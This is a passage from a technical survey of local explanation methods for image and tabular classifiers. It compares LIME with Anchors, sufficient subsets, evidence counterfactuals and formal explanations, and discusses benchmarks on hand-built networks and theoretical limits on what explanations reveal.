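Switching from black fill to blur contributed more to SLICE's stability than removing patches did. SLICE chooses the amount of blur that gives the surrogate the highest adjusted R². A light blur changes the classifier's output only slightly, and small changes are usually easier to fit with a linear model. Some of the stability may therefore come from the easier task of predicting the effect of slightly blurring a patch instead of hiding it. SLICE's median advantage over LIME was only 0.002 to 0.008 in insertion area and 0.005 to 0.01 in deletion area, and it took about four times as long.

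Removing patches with unstable signs can also discard patches that matter to the prediction. If a patch raises the score by 0.5 when its neighbour is visible and lowers it by 0.5 when the neighbour is hidden, its average effect is zero and the sign of its coefficient depends on noise. SLICE would drop the patch, even though hiding it lowers the original image's score by 0.5.

Using more copies is a simpler remedy when the classifier takes little compute to run. It reduces random variation without a prior and without changing what the coefficients measure. Repeating LIME is still a useful check, since users shouldn't rely much on a patch that appears in the top five in only half of the runs.

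### Better samples and non-linear surrogates

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 improve the fit by choosing different samples, replacing the linear surrogate, or both. Their published tests all use tabular data.

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, change both the sampling and the surrogate. Their method, HF-LIME, draws samples from a ball around the input, with distances that follow the kernel. It then fits a sum of bent lines built from terms such as max(0, x − t), which is zero up to t and rises steadily after it. An older method, LEMON, uses the same sampling with a linear surrogate, so comparing it with LIME and HF-LIME helps to separate the two effects. Across five data sets, three classifiers and six kernel widths, LEMON's root mean squared error was 47% lower than LIME's on average. HF-LIME's was 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's.

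Most of the gain thus came from the sampling. However, the scoring inputs came from the same kind of ball as LEMON's and HF-LIME's samples, which put LIME at a disadvantage. The comparison between HF-LIME and LEMON is fairer because both were trained on samples like the scoring inputs.

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) fits its surrogate near the boundary where the prediction changes. For each of 150 points near the input, it finds a small change that flips the classifier's label, then another that flips it back. It fits a logistic regression to the resulting pairs, which lie close to the boundary on either side. Over 18 combinations of data set and classifier, the best version of ABLE had an average R² of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME.

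This comparison is weaker than it looks because Khadka and colleagues scored each method on its own neighbourhood. A surrogate tested on points very close to the input may have an easier task than one tested over a wide area. ABLE also did not always score higher. For TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, LIME scored 0.946 on the Adult data, while the best version of ABLE scored 0.874.

A more flexible surrogate can fit the classifier better with the same kind of samples. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) first fit an ordinary decision tree, then turned it into a small neural network with gradual instead of abrupt splits, and adjusted the network to match the classifier. They compared it with linear and ordinary tree surrogates on eight data sets. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between explanations from repeated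 runs.

| Data | R², linear | R², tree | R², neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural tree had the best fit on seven of the eight data sets, by a wide margin on California Housing. On Ames Housing the linear surrogate was clearly better, so flexibility doesn't guarantee a closer fit. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that lower stability may help by raising the chance of finding a more faithful explanation. That seems optimistic, because a user who runs the method once can't tell whether that run found one.

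None of these three studies kept only the top features and checked whether the classifier repeated its prediction. Their gains are evidence of better surrogate fidelity, but they don't establish whether the features shown to a user are more often sufficient to reproduce the prediction.

### Which failures a better fit can cure

The classifier gives a masked image the same label however well the surrogate fits. A better surrogate can only lead LIME to highlight a different region, or help the user predict that a region won't be enough to reproduce the original prediction.

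Using more perturbed copies of the image, or sampling them more efficiently, helps most when the wrong patches rank highest because of noise. The display should then include patches with larger average effects. This makes the classifier more likely to give the highlighted region alone the same label, but doesn't guarantee it.

A surrogate that can represent interactions also helps when parts work only in combination. For the classifier that needs both A and B, a tree with two splits matches all four outputs, and its branches show that A alone scores 0. But the user loses this benefit if the program reduces the tree to one importance score per patch and highlights the top five, because the highlights don't show which patches work only together.

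A better fit doesn't fix the other failures described in earlier sections. When the region contains too little of the evidence, the surrogate may already be accurate, like the dog surrogate with an R² of 0.997. When another class overtakes the predicted one, the user also needs surrogates for the competing classes, or a joint surrogate such as LIMEtree. ABLE's version for more than two classes also models them together, but only near the boundaries its search finds. When the network is responding to the mask, a surrogate with an R² of 1 reproduces that response exactly, so its coefficients can be precise and stable without explaining the original prediction.

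## Explanations required to keep or to change the prediction

A program can search directly for parts of the input that reproduce the prediction, instead of taking the five parts with LIME's largest coefficients and then checking whether they do. Other programs search for parts whose removal changes the prediction. Both kinds run the classifier on each candidate, so every explanation they return has the required effect on the prediction, but it may still be long, unreadable or uninformative.

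### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who created LIME, proposed an alternative of this kind in *Anchors* (2018). In their example, a sentiment classifier labels "This movie is not bad" as positive. LIME gives "not" a positive weight, and a reader who applies that weight to a sentence containing "not good" will predict the wrong label. An anchor is a rule that states when it applies. In this example, it applies when the sentence contains both "not" and "bad".

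Let x be the input, z a randomly altered copy of it, and f the label the classifier returns. A rule A has two properties:

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A)

coverage(A) = P(z satisfies A)

A rule that x satisfies is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which the paper sets at 0.95. The program returns the anchor with the largest coverage among those it finds.

The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. Computing precision exactly would take too many runs of the classifier, so the program estimates it from samples, most of them drawn for the rules that might be the best. It keeps the ten best rules at each length, so a poor early choice does less harm, and accepts a rule only when the samples give statistical confidence that its precision exceeds τ.

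For photographs, the conditions are superpixels, and the program covers everything else with another photograph. One anchor for "beagle" consisted of several parts of the dog. Inception-v3 still predicted "beagle" with over 90% confidence when composites showed those parts under water or on a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that such images are unrealistic and that users cannot compare these anchors across photographs.

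In a study with 26 students, anchors helped people recognise when an explanation did not apply. The students predicted a classifier's outputs on new census records and could answer "I don't know". After one anchor, they answered only 43% of the questions but got all of those right, whereas after one LIME explanation they answered 89% and got 68% of those right. After two explanations, however, LIME users were slightly more accurate on the same data (90% against 87%).

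Anchors become long when the classifier is nearly undecided. For one person whose predicted probability of a high income was 0.57, the anchor needed nine of the twelve features. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful in such cases. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that anchors are uninformative for decision trees of unrestricted depth but informative for shallow ones.

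### Sufficient input subsets

An anchor has to hold for many altered copies, whereas a sufficient input subset has to pass on only one, the copy that hides everything else. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define it as a minimal set S for which

f_c(S) ≥ τ

where f_c is again the score of the predicted class and τ is a threshold chosen by the user. They replace each hidden feature with its average value.

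To find such a set, the program starts with the whole input and repeatedly hides the feature whose removal lowers the score least, until every feature is hidden. It then restores the features in reverse order and stops when the score reaches τ. To look for another such set, it hides the first one and repeats the search on the rest of the input.

Removing features one at a time handles interactions better than adding them. If a classifier needs both A and B, adding either one alone doesn't raise the score, but a search that removes features will keep both until the end. No single feature can be dropped from the resulting set without the score falling below τ, although a smaller sufficient set may exist elsewhere. Each search takes roughly p² runs of the classifier for p features, which is feasible for a short text but slow for an image's individual pixels.

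Carter and colleagues compared their method with LIME on a neural network that rated beer reviews for aroma. When they kept only as many of LIME's top words as their own subset contained, the score often fell well below the threshold. They then added words in LIME's order until the score reached it. This took a median of 7.2% of the review and 84% in the worst case, compared with 3.9% and 17% for their method.

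The comparison favours their method because it searches for what the test measures. LIME was also at a disadvantage because it deleted words when fitting its surrogate, while the test replaced them with an average word vector. The results still show that ranking by average effect can be an inefficient way to build a sufficient set.

### Evidence counterfactuals

To explain a prediction by what would change it, Vermeire and Martens use SEDC, short for "search for evidence counterfactual". This is the method that hid two superpixels near a chihuahua's nose in an earlier section. Its aim is a set E of superpixels such that

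label(N∖E) ≠ c, and label(N∖E′) = c for every smaller set E′ inside E

SEDC first hides one superpixel at a time. If no single superpixel changes the label when hidden, it takes the one that lowered the predicted class's score most and hides it together with each of the others. It keeps expanding the set that has lowered the score most so far, and stops when at least one set in a round changes the label. If several do, it returns the one with the largest drop in score.

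This shortcut avoids trying every combination, but it doesn't guarantee that E is as small as possible. Vermeire and Martens checked the results for 100 photographs of cats. In 96 cases no smaller part of E changed the label, in two a smaller part did, and in the other two there were too many subsets to check within 15 seconds.

They also ran LIME and SHAP ten times on each of the 100 photographs and hid as many top superpixels as SEDC had needed to change the label. The label changed in 48.7% of cases with LIME and 61.9% with SHAP, compared with 100% by construction for SEDC. LIME's top superpixels were therefore necessary for the prediction only about half the time. The test was demanding, though, because SEDC's sets are usually close to the minimum size, and hiding one or two more of LIME's superpixels might have changed many of the remaining labels.

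A variant called SEDC-T searches for parts whose removal changes the prediction to a chosen class, which is useful for explaining mistakes. When the network labelled a photograph of a beacon "missile", SEDC-T traced the error to clouds that resembled a missile's exhaust. For 86% of 2,121 misclassified photographs, it found, within 15 seconds, a set of parts whose removal produced the correct label.

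### One photograph, three explanations

LIME, a sufficient subset and an evidence counterfactual can highlight different parts of the same photograph and all be correct. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog" if its dog score is at least 0.50, and "not dog" otherwise. We divide a photograph of a dog on a lead into the lead, the muzzle and the ears.

| Shown | Dog score | Label |
|---|---|---|
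| nothing | 0.05 | not dog |
| lead | 0.40 | not dog |
| muzzle | 0.05 | not dog |
| ears | 0.10 | not dog |
| lead and muzzle | 0.40 | not dog |
| lead and ears | 0.45 | not dog |
| muzzle and ears | 0.60 | dog |
| all three | 0.95 | dog |

With equal weights, LIME's coefficients are 0.35 for the lead, 0.30 for the ears and 0.25 for the muzzle. If LIME highlights only one part, it will be the lead. This is correct, because adding the lead always raises the score by exactly 0.35.

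The smallest sufficient subset at τ = 0.50 is the muzzle and the ears, which score 0.60 without the lead. SEDC returns the ears alone. Hiding either the ears or the muzzle changes the label, but hiding the ears lowers the score more, from 0.95 to 0.40.

The lead never affects the label, so it is neither sufficient nor necessary. If all eight rows are equally likely, the rule "the lead is visible" has a precision of 0.25, no better than an empty rule. The rule "the muzzle and ears are visible" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25. The lead is therefore relevant to a user who wants to know what raises the classifier's confidence, but a user who wants to know what decides the label needs the muzzle and ears.

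The threshold can also change the sufficient subset. At τ = 0.90, the subset includes all three parts, because the muzzle and ears no longer score high enough without the lead.

### Guarantees for every value of the other features

The methods above test a limited number of altered inputs. Formal methods instead prove that no possible values of the other features would change the prediction. Suppose the input has the values v₁, v₂ and so on, and the classifier gives it the label c. A set S is a formal sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, if

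label(x) = c for every x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S

and no smaller part of S has this property. The counterpart is a contrastive explanation, a minimal set of features that can change the label if they are free to take other values while the rest stay fixed.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, compute such reasons for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They translate the trees into a logical formula and start with all the features fixed. For each feature in turn, a solver checks whether the label could change if that feature were also allowed to vary. If it couldn't, they drop the feature from the reason permanently. Unlike LIME, this method requires access to the model's internals.

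In one of their examples, a small model that classifies animals labels a pit viper as a reptile. Anchors explains this label by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the same data set also has none of these, but the model labels it as an amphibian. The formal reason for the pit viper's label is that it has no feathers, milk, fins or legs, but has a backbone and a tail. The model labels any animal that meets these six conditions as a reptile.

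The model's published weights show that replacing "has a tail" with "is venomous" in that reason gives another valid set of six features. Changing either feature alone leaves the pit viper's label as it is, so neither is necessary, but changing both makes the model classify it as an amphibian. Even a proven explanation can therefore omit a feature that matters.

### Checking LIME against formal explanations

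Ignatiev and colleagues also used their solver to audit LIME and Anchors on five tabular data sets. They had LIME choose as many features as a formal explanation contained, then checked whether fixing those features guaranteed the prediction. An explanation failed if the solver found any counterexample among all possible inputs.

| Data | LIME failed | Anchors failed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 61.3% | 80.5% |
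| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% |

Some explanations that passed contained features they didn't need. On German credit, only 0.1% of LIME's explanations were both sufficient and minimal.

These rates are high partly because the standard is strict. LIME does not guarantee sufficiency, and an anchor with 95% precision can have exceptions, so a single counterexample does not refute it. The audit still shows that users can't treat either kind of explanation as a guarantee.

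Many of the counterexamples may also be inputs that could never occur. For example, a solver that treats features as independent will consider a husband who has never married. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) therefore extracted rules such as "a husband is married" from the training data and excluded inputs that broke them. It repeated the audit on 62 versions of 24 data sets. The table shows the average share of correct explanations before and after applying the rules.

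| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarised neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchors | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

Much of the apparent failure thus came from impossible inputs. With those inputs excluded, LIME was still wrong more than a third of the time on boosted trees and more than half the time on the other models. The extracted rules were about 99% accurate on held-out data, so they may also have excluded a few inputs that can occur.

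The rules also changed the formal explanations. For decision lists on the Adult data, they reduced the average size of the smallest sufficient reasons from 7.5 features to 3.7 and increased that of the smallest contrastive explanations from 1.0 to 1.6. Formal explanations therefore depend on which inputs count as possible, much as the results of masking experiments depend on what replaces the masked region.

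Formal methods can be fast on small models. In 2022, Yu and colleagues needed about 0.08 seconds per sufficient reason for boosted trees and 0.2 seconds for binarised networks, while LIME took 0.1 and 15.6 seconds respectively. But the hidden layers of their largest networks had only 64, 32, 24 and 2 units. In the 2019 audit, when LIME's or Anchors' explanation had failed, finding the smallest possible reason for a German credit prediction with 21 features took about a minute on average. These results show that exact guarantees are practical for small tabular models, but they don't show the same for deep networks that classify photographs.

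### When the sufficient pixels mean nothing to people

The main objection to defining an explanation as a set of parts that reproduces the prediction is that such a set can be meaningless. The whole input always reproduces the prediction but explains nothing. Requiring the set to be small rules out the whole input, but small sets can be meaningless in another way.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for pixels sufficient to keep the prediction in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They kept 5% of each image, about 51 pixels, and replaced the rest with the average value. A ResNet20 trained on whole images classified 92.5% of these reduced images correctly, matching its accuracy on whole images, and its average confidence was slightly higher. Its accuracy fell to 10%, no better than chance, when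 the 5% was chosen at random. Four people classified 100 of the reduced images and got 19% right.

On ImageNet, an Inception-v3 network needed on average only 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. For a pizza, those pixels were mostly on the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network is highly confident in a class based on pixels that look like nonsense to people.

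They argue that an explanation method should report such pixels if the network relies on them, and that methods biased towards what people expect can hide the problem. This is a good reply to the complaint that the explanations look wrong. In the beer-review experiment, the sentences people had marked as relevant to aroma often didn't preserve the network's rating either.

It is less clear that the network relies on those pixels when it classifies the whole photograph. The search tries many masks and keeps the ones that preserve a high score, so it may find combinations of pixels and blank areas that happen to trigger the class. Tests on the 5% remnants from one ResNet18 supported this concern. That network classified 94.8% of them correctly, but a second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, classified only 25.8% correctly.

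Carter and colleagues reply that the pixels contain real patterns in the data, because new networks trained only on the remnants learned to classify other remnants. A new ResNet20 reached 92.49% accuracy, compared with about 50% for one trained on random pixels. But they had chosen the pixels to preserve the original network's prediction, so the pixels' positions could reveal that prediction, as with the masks in ROAR. The new network's accuracy was almost identical to the original's 92.48% on the same remnants, as one would expect if it had learned to infer the original's predictions from them.

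Changing how the networks train gives stronger evidence that overinterpretation matters. When Carter and colleagues randomly hid a fifth of the pixels during both training and testing, the ResNet20 needed larger sufficient subsets. Its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.0% on ordinary test images but rose from 69% to 75% on corrupted ones. This fits their view that relying on tiny patterns makes a network fragile, although random hiding could also have improved its robustness in other ways.

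LIME, Anchors and SEDC show or hide whole superpixels, so they can't return 51 scattered pixels. This makes their explanations of photographs easier to read, but a recognisable patch may contain only a few pixels that affect the prediction. If LIME highlights a dog's ear, the network may be responding to the ear's shape or to a few pixels along its edge, and the highlighted patch looks the same in both cases.

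## Tests on models whose reasoning is known, and what no local explanation can prove

Running a classifier on a highlighted region shows how it responds to that region, but not how it arrives at the response. Suppose one classifier detects a square by its corners and another by its straight edges, but both give the same scores whichever superpixels are hidden. LIME then returns the same coefficients for both, and showing the region alone or hiding it can't tell them apart either.

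In *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) distinguish external fidelity, how often an explanation and a model agree on the prediction, from internal fidelity, how well the explanation matches the process that produced the prediction. They count removing features as a test of internal fidelity, but such tests also record only inputs and outputs. To check an explanation against the process, researchers need a model whose process they already know. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists models used for this purpose, including linear regressions, decision trees and small neural networks with hand-set weights.

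### Why designed data is not enough

Even if a researcher designs images in which only certain objects are useful for classification, a network trained on them may not use all of those objects. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on just two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network labelled both images correctly. It also labelled both correctly when given only the objects near the edge, but with only the central objects it got one right, no better than guessing.

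Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network completely ignored the central objects. Their test supports a slightly weaker claim, that the central objects were neither enough for the labels nor needed for them. The objects could still have affected the scores. Either way, a researcher who graded explanations by the designed objects could have marked down an explanation that correctly left out the centre. Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the general problem that many models can be equally accurate while using different information.

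### A network that counts colours

Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand as well. In their main test, each image contains four patches of different colours on a dark background, and the network has to pick the colour with the most pixels. It recognises a colour by its red, green and blue values, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Write ReLU(x) for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

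I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

equals 1 if x is greater than i and 0 if it isn't, and

I_N(x) = ReLU(I_{>N−1}(x) − I_{>N}(x))

equals 1 only if x is exactly N. With N = 5, for example, an x of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and an x of 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0. Three of these units make a detector for the colour (R, G, B):

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

Later layers add up the detected pixels of each colour, and a softmax turns the four totals into probabilities. The correct explanation therefore gives +1 to pixels of the winning colour, −1 to pixels of the other three colours, and 0 to the background. Each coloured pixel changes its colour's total by exactly one, but it changes the probabilities more when the leading totals are close.

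The network also imitates how trained networks behave on unfamiliar images. Extra channels respond to any colour that is neither a patch colour nor the background, and they disturb the totals through random connections. The background is (20, 20, 20), so filling a hidden area with pure black makes the output unpredictable, although a person would hardly notice the difference between the two colours. Integrated gradients, the gradient-based method from an earlier section, failed the test with black as its reference colour and passed with the true background. LIME's default fill would also disturb this network, because the mean colour of a superpixel that mixes coloured and background pixels usually matches neither a patch colour nor the background.

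### How LIME scored

To score an explanation, Zhang and colleagues scale its values to lie between −1 and 1. If a_j is the value for pixel j and g_j is the correct value, then

precision = Σ |a_j · g_j| / Σ |a_j|

recall = Σ |a_j · g_j| / Σ |g_j|

They combine the two into an F-score, and a method fails if its F-score is below a chosen threshold. They score positive and negative values both separately and together.

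LIME's result depended on how it divided the image. It failed at a threshold of 0.5 with Felzenszwalb's algorithm, which groups pixels using a graph, and at 0.6 with quickshift. It passed at both thresholds with Segment Anything.

These thresholds are stricter for LIME than they look. Each pixel inside a patch has an even chance of being background, but LIME has to give every pixel in a superpixel the same value. An explanation that outlines the winning patch perfectly and gives all its pixels a value of 1 has a recall of 1 but a precision of about 0.5, for an F-score of about 0.67. An explanation made of whole patches therefore can't score much above the 0.6 threshold. In the paper's ranking by positive pixels, LIME with quickshift came first of eight methods, although black reference colours put some of the others at a disadvantage.

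Zhang and colleagues call a method faithful for a set of models if its score reaches the threshold on every model in the set. One failure refutes that claim for the settings used, but a pass on one network does not prove that the method will pass on another. A failure on this network may not carry over to photographs, where superpixels are rarely half object and half background at the level of single pixels. The test shows that segmentation alone can determine whether LIME finds the pixels a network uses, which experiments on ordinary networks could only suggest.

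### Checking the behavioural scores against the known answer

Researchers can also use models whose reasoning is known to test the scores that earlier experiments relied on. Zhang and colleagues ranked the eight methods by insertion, by deletion and by Sensitivity-N. Sensitivity-N hides random sets of pixels and measures how well the change in output tracks the sum of the hidden pixels' attributions. They then compared each ranking with the ranking by F-score, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

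The paper's reported correlations don't match the rankings in its appendix, so the table gives both the reported correlations and those calculated from the rankings.

| Score | Network disturbed by unfamiliar colours: reported | From rankings | Not disturbed: reported | From rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | −0.36 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | −0.19 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

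In both sets of figures, all three scores agreed less with the known answer when unfamiliar colours disturbed the network. Eight methods are too few to measure the drop precisely. Part of it may come from the scoring, because the appendix ranks methods by positive pixels in one condition and by all relevant pixels in the other.

In a simpler test, a hand-built network counted white pixels and returned the remainder after division by 30. The altered images used the true background as fill, and adapted versions of the three scores agreed almost perfectly with the known answer (0.94 to 1.00). Behavioural scores can therefore be good guides when the altered images don't disrupt the network's computation, but nobody knows in advance whether that condition holds for a trained network.

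### LIME and SHAP on decision trees

A decision tree's steps are easier to read than a network's. Velmurugan and colleagues trained one tree on each of six tabular data sets and took the features on an input's path through the tree as the correct explanation. For one diabetes prediction, the path tested only the patient's glucose level and number of pregnancies.

Recall is the share of these path features that appear among the explanation's top n features. Velmurugan and colleagues set n to the length of the tree's longest path, or to two-thirds of the features when the path was longer than the feature list. Precision is the share of features with weights in the top quarter that lie on the path. They averaged ten explanations per input to reduce noise, and used TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP made for trees. The table adds the recall that n randomly chosen features would get.

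| Data (number of features) | Random recall | LIME recall | SHAP recall | LIME precision | SHAP precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (8) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Bike sharing (12) | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boston house prices (13) | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Breast cancer (30) | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Student results (58) | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
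| Adult income (104) | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

LIME did about as well as SHAP on the four data sets with the fewest features, but had clearly worse recall on the other two. Velmurugan and colleagues attribute the worse recall to LIME's instability when there are many features to sample. LIME's 0.76 on Adult income is more impressive than its 0.80 on bike sharing, where a random choice would get 0.67.

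A LIME explanation that omits a feature on the path or includes one off it isn't always wrong. LIME's samples include inputs that take other branches of the tree, so a feature tested only on those branches can have a correct non-zero average effect. A feature on the path may have little effect if both sides of its split lead to similar predictions. The test measures how well LIME recovers the path. Most readers would expect an explanation to do that, but it isn't exactly what LIME's coefficients estimate.

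A behavioural test on the same trees missed a real difference between LIME and SHAP. Velmurugan and colleagues changed the important features' values, first within the range that the explanation treated as relevant and then to just outside it. The prediction should stay the same in the first case and change in the second. On the student results, it never changed, whether the ranges came from LIME or SHAP, so the two methods got identical scores even though SHAP had recovered 99% of the path features and LIME 80%. Velmurugan and colleagues think the changes were too small to move an input to another leaf.

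They also warn that high fidelity on a simple transparent model doesn't imply high fidelity on a complex one.

### Similar accuracy, different explanations

Some researchers want to use a model's explanation to learn about something other than the model. For example, if a network predicts people's judgments well, its highlighted regions might show which parts of an image people respond to. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* tested this idea on ratings of how authentic AI-generated images look.

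The study used 1,367 images rated by 25 people. The researchers kept six pretrained vision networks unchanged and trained a small network on top of each to predict the average rating. They repeated this ten times per network with different random starts and training images. They then explained the predictions with LIME, using up to 150 superpixels and 1,200 copies per image, with each superpixel shown in a copy with a probability of 70%.

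The table gives the correlation of each network's predictions with the authenticity ratings and with separate ratings of image quality. The fourth column is the correlation with authenticity after removing the effect of quality from both the predictions and the authenticity ratings. The last column is the average correlation between LIME's maps for the ten versions of each network.

| Network | Authenticity | Quality | Authenticity without quality | LIME agreement between versions |
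|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

LIME's maps were similar between versions of one network but correlated only weakly between different networks, where the two VGG networks had the most similar maps. Masking small squares of pixels gave even less agreement, with correlations near zero for every pair except the two VGG networks (0.35). Grad-CAM's maps agreed somewhat better between different networks, but still much less than within one network.

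Poorly fitting surrogates might explain some of this, since LIME's average R² was only about 0.44 to 0.60. Random noise is a less likely cause, because the maps for different versions of a network agreed well and the comparison between networks used the average of ten maps. But the versions shared all their pretrained layers, so they probably differed less than separately trained networks would.

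The networks also differed in accuracy, with a typical error of 7.10 points on a 100-point scale for Barlow Twins and 9.85 for ResNet152. Some pairs were closer, such as Barlow Twins and DenseNet161 (7.48), but even two models whose scores each have a correlation of 0.6 with the same ratings can disagree on many images. The study is therefore evidence that networks with similar accuracy can have different explanations, but it doesn't show what happens when two networks agree on the score of every image.

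The quality ratings show this without relying on any heatmap. People's authenticity and quality ratings correlated at 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity fairly well by tracking quality. The VGG networks apparently did this, because their success almost disappeared once quality was removed. EfficientNetB3 was slightly less accurate than either VGG network but did pick up something specific to authenticity. Choosing a network by accuracy alone would therefore have given a worse guide to what makes an image look authentic.

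The networks may really have used different parts of the images, so these results don't show that LIME was wrong about any one network. They do undermine using a network's explanation to infer which cues people use, because the choice of network largely decides which cues the explanation highlights. The study's authors reasonably call such explanations weak evidence of how people judge images.

They also averaged the predictions of all 60 versions, which raised the correlation with people's ratings to 0.73. For this combined model, LIME's maps had a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.6 with the maps from masking small squares. Without a known answer, there is no way to tell which method's maps were closer to the truth.

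### When an explanation narrows the possibilities

Hand-built models can show that a method fails, but they can't show what a user could conclude from a successful explanation. Günther and colleagues study this question mathematically by asking whether an explanation rules out any behaviour that the prediction alone left possible.

Suppose a user knows that a classifier, like the earlier two-part examples, is an on/off rule for parts A and B and outputs 1 when both are present. Its output could be 0 or 1 for A alone, for B alone and for neither, so there are eight possible rules. If LIME gives coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5, only two rules fit, "needs A and B" and "needs A or B". The explanation has eliminated the other six, but the remaining two give opposite outputs for A alone.

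For the general definition, let F be the set of functions that the model could be, given what the user already knows. Let f be the actual model, x₀ the input and E the explanation method. Then

F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

F_explain = {g in F_predict : E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)}

The functions in each set can give certain combinations of outputs on further inputs drawn at random. The explanation is *informative* if, for some number of inputs, there is a positive probability that F_explain allows fewer combinations than F_predict. An explanation that merely repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but uninformative.

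Günther and colleagues prove that the answer depends on how complex the model might be.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable functions, even with bounded gradients; polynomials of any degree | functions with bounded gradients that change at a limited rate; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP values | trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
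| Anchor with precision below 1 | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Some input with a different label | trees of any depth; continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
| The closest input with a different label | – | trees of any depth; continuous functions |

The result for sums of one-feature trees is the most surprising, because SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to such a sum exactly. But it does so only at the feature's current value, and if the trees can have any depth, the contribution at a slightly different value could be anything. The closest input with a different label is more useful because every nearer input must keep the original label. Practical search programs rarely guarantee that the input they find is the closest.

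### Two models with the same prediction and gradient

Suppose a model scores loan applications by savings x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and approves scores of at least 0.5. Here are two possible models:

f(x) = 0.6 + 0.4(x − 0.5)

g(x) = 0.6 − 0.4(x − 0.5) + 0.02·sin(40(x − 0.5))

For an applicant with x = 0.5, both models give a score of 0.6 and have a slope of 0.4 (for g, the slope is −0.4 + 0.02 × 40). A gradient explanation of either model would therefore indicate to this applicant that more savings raise the score.

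| Savings | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.44 (refuse) | 0.77 (approve) |
| 0.50 | 0.60 (approve) | 0.60 (approve) |
| 0.51 | 0.604 (approve) | 0.604 (approve) |
| 0.90 | 0.76 (approve) | 0.43 (refuse) |

Very close to 0.5, the explanation is correct for both models, but under g an applicant who saved much more because of it would lose the loan.

Knowing how quickly the slope can change would help. If it changes by at most β per unit of x, then a model with this score and slope must satisfy

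|score(x) − 0.6 − 0.4(x − 0.5)| ≤ (β/2)(x − 0.5)²

With β = 2, the score at x = 0.9 must lie between 0.60 and 0.92, so the model approves the loan. Setting β = 2 rules out g, whose slope changes at a rate of up to 32. At x = 0.1, the range is 0.28 to 0.60, so the model could either approve or reject the loan.

### How far the theorems apply to LIME

The theorems concern tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave text and other kinds of data for future work. They mention LIME only as one of several methods that compute a variant of the gradient, and say that many of their negative results also apply to any explanation derived from the raw gradient. But LIME usually samples a much wider region than the immediate neighbourhood a gradient describes. A linear surrogate fitted to savings from 0 to 1 would have a slope of 0.4 for f and about −0.4 for g, which would easily distinguish them.

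A similar argument does apply to any single run of LIME, however. A run on tabular data scores a limited number of samples, and two models that agree on those samples get the same surrogate. If the user knows only that the model is continuous, the model's scores on other inputs could be anything. For images, even a run that tried all 2⁷² combinations of 72 superpixels would test versions of only one photograph, and two classifiers could agree on all of them and differ on another photograph.

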